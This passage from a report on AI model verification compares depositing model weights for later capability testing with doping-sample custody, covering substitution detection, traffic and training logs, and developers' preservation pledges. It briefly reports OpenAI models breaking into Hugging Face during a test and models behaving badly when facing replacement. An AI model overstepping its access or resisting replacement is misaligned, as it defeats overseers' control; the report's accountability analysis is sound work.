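In the short-answer setting, the 2024 test detected none of the substitutions when a tenth of the answers came from the previous release. *API-TAIL* is clearly better. The table shows that it easily detects an unrelated model but sometimes misses a closely related one, which is what a dishonest depositor would choose. These results also come from a company testing its own method, on two families of claimed model.

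The company designed its test to catch providers who save money on some requests. A depositor who swaps a model replaces all of it, which should be easier to detect than replacing a tenth of the answers. But when a quarter of the answers came from the previous release on the developer's own service, the test caught only 7 per cent of cases in ordinary use.

The examiner can apply these methods to an archive only with answers from when the model was in public use. Customers and researchers have plenty, but a developer could claim that somebody had edited them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more dependable record. A device on the data centre's outside connections would hash everything that goes in and out and give the hashes to the verifier. Later, separate computers that the verifier trusts could run the stored model on the original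 inputs and check whether it produces the recorded outputs. The party that holds the model would no longer control everything needed to check it, as with split custody of urine samples.

A large record of real traffic is also more likely than a small test to reveal rare differences. Suppose two models differ only when a request contains a certain phrase, and one request in 100,000 does. A test with 200 questions drawn from ordinary requests has a 0.2 per cent chance of including the phrase, while a record of 10 million real requests would contain it about 100 times. But if nobody used the phrase while the model was in service, comparing recorded answers could not reveal the difference.

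### Records made during training

A third approach is to record how the weights were produced. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that training chips periodically save copies of the weights, hash them, and either store the hashes or send them to a server that inspectors trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the next step, in which inspectors take the records from a sample of chips and check whether the declared training run could have produced them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of logging on individual chips was one to five years away.

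*SciCheck* (2026) is a later, similar system. It divides a training run into segments and records each segment's starting weights, ending weights and training data. After each pass through the data, the developer puts these records into a hash tree and publishes the root. A verifier then reruns segments that are drawn at random only after the root is published. Rerunning a genuine segment reproduces the recorded ending weights apart from tiny rounding differences, so a larger mismatch shows that the segment was invented.

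If 1 per cent of the segments are false, rerunning 100 of them gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, and rerunning 300 gives 95 per cent.

If a developer deposited an early checkpoint, rerunning segments would not by itself reveal this, because every segment up to that checkpoint would be genuine. The published roots would reveal it if they showed that training continued afterwards. A developer could still avoid detection by ending the public record early and finishing training in secret, so the training record needs a link to the deployed model, such as an attested hash.

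These records take up a lot of storage space. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a related system for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. It added 11 to 36 per cent to the cost of training across the models its developers tried.

### What is easier than with urine, and what is harder

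A B sample may contain only 30 millilitres of urine, and every test uses some of it up. A stored model, by contrast, can be copied exactly and tested as often as examiners like. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one large disk, so several custodians in different countries could each hold a copy. Comparing the copies' hashes would show if one had changed.

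A stolen model works as well for the thief as for its owner, whereas a stolen bottle of urine can do little harm. The thief can also remove the model's safety filters. The models most worth keeping for later tests of dangerous capabilities are the ones whose theft would matter most, and every additional copy gives a thief another place to try. Places that store models do attract intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model repository Hugging Face during a test, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

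One compromise is to publish the hash and leave the weights with the developer. The outside body would then have no weights for a thief to steal, and the hash would expose any later alteration. But the developer could still delete the model or claim to have lost it, and nobody can rebuild a model from its hash. This risk is more than theoretical, since the Moscow laboratory destroyed samples in 2014.

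A better arrangement is to give an outside custodian an encrypted copy and divide the key among several other bodies, so that, for example, any three of five can unlock it together. The custodian could not read the model, the developer could not destroy the only copy, and no single keyholder could release it. The model could still be stolen when the keyholders unlock it for a retest, so they would need a secure place to run it.

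Unlike frozen urine, which changes slowly, a model's files do not change at all, but the software and chips needed to run them go out of use. Even in the short term, the same model can behave a little differently on different systems. Cai and colleagues switched off all deliberate randomness and sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small models. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

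In 2036, an examiner may find that a model from 2026 gives different answers from those on record. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the files since the deposit, but the difference could still come from newer software or an earlier substitution. To help separate these explanations, the archive should include the original software and a few hundred reference questions, with the model's answers and the probability it gave each token. The custodian should also run the model every year or so, while engineers who know the old system are still available and its chips still work.

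### What have developers promised, and what does the law ask?

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says it will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

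Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise: some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users were attached to older models, researchers could still learn from them, and the models might conceivably have interests of their own. Letting anyone check its safety claims was not one of the reasons. A later test for dangerous capabilities would fit under research, but the company does not mention one.

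The commitment also leaves out much of what such a test would need. Anthropic says it will keep the weights and a report on each model's deployment, including interviews with the model, but it does not promise to keep the system prompts, filters or software, to publish hashes, or to place a copy with anyone else. If the company closed or another firm took it over, the promise might end just when outsiders most wanted to examine its old models.

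The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and disclose certain facts, and it provides for monitoring after release. A code of practice gives the details. Abraham and Bucknall observe that such rules often depend on whether a change to a model is "material" or "substantial", without clearly defining either word. They also found that current rules mainly concern the model itself, whereas many changes after release affect prompts, filters and routing.

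Good documents would help a later examiner see which version of the model the developer tested, how, and with what results. But just as a new steroid test needs a stored sample as well as the doping control form, a new test for a dangerous capability needs a model to run on.
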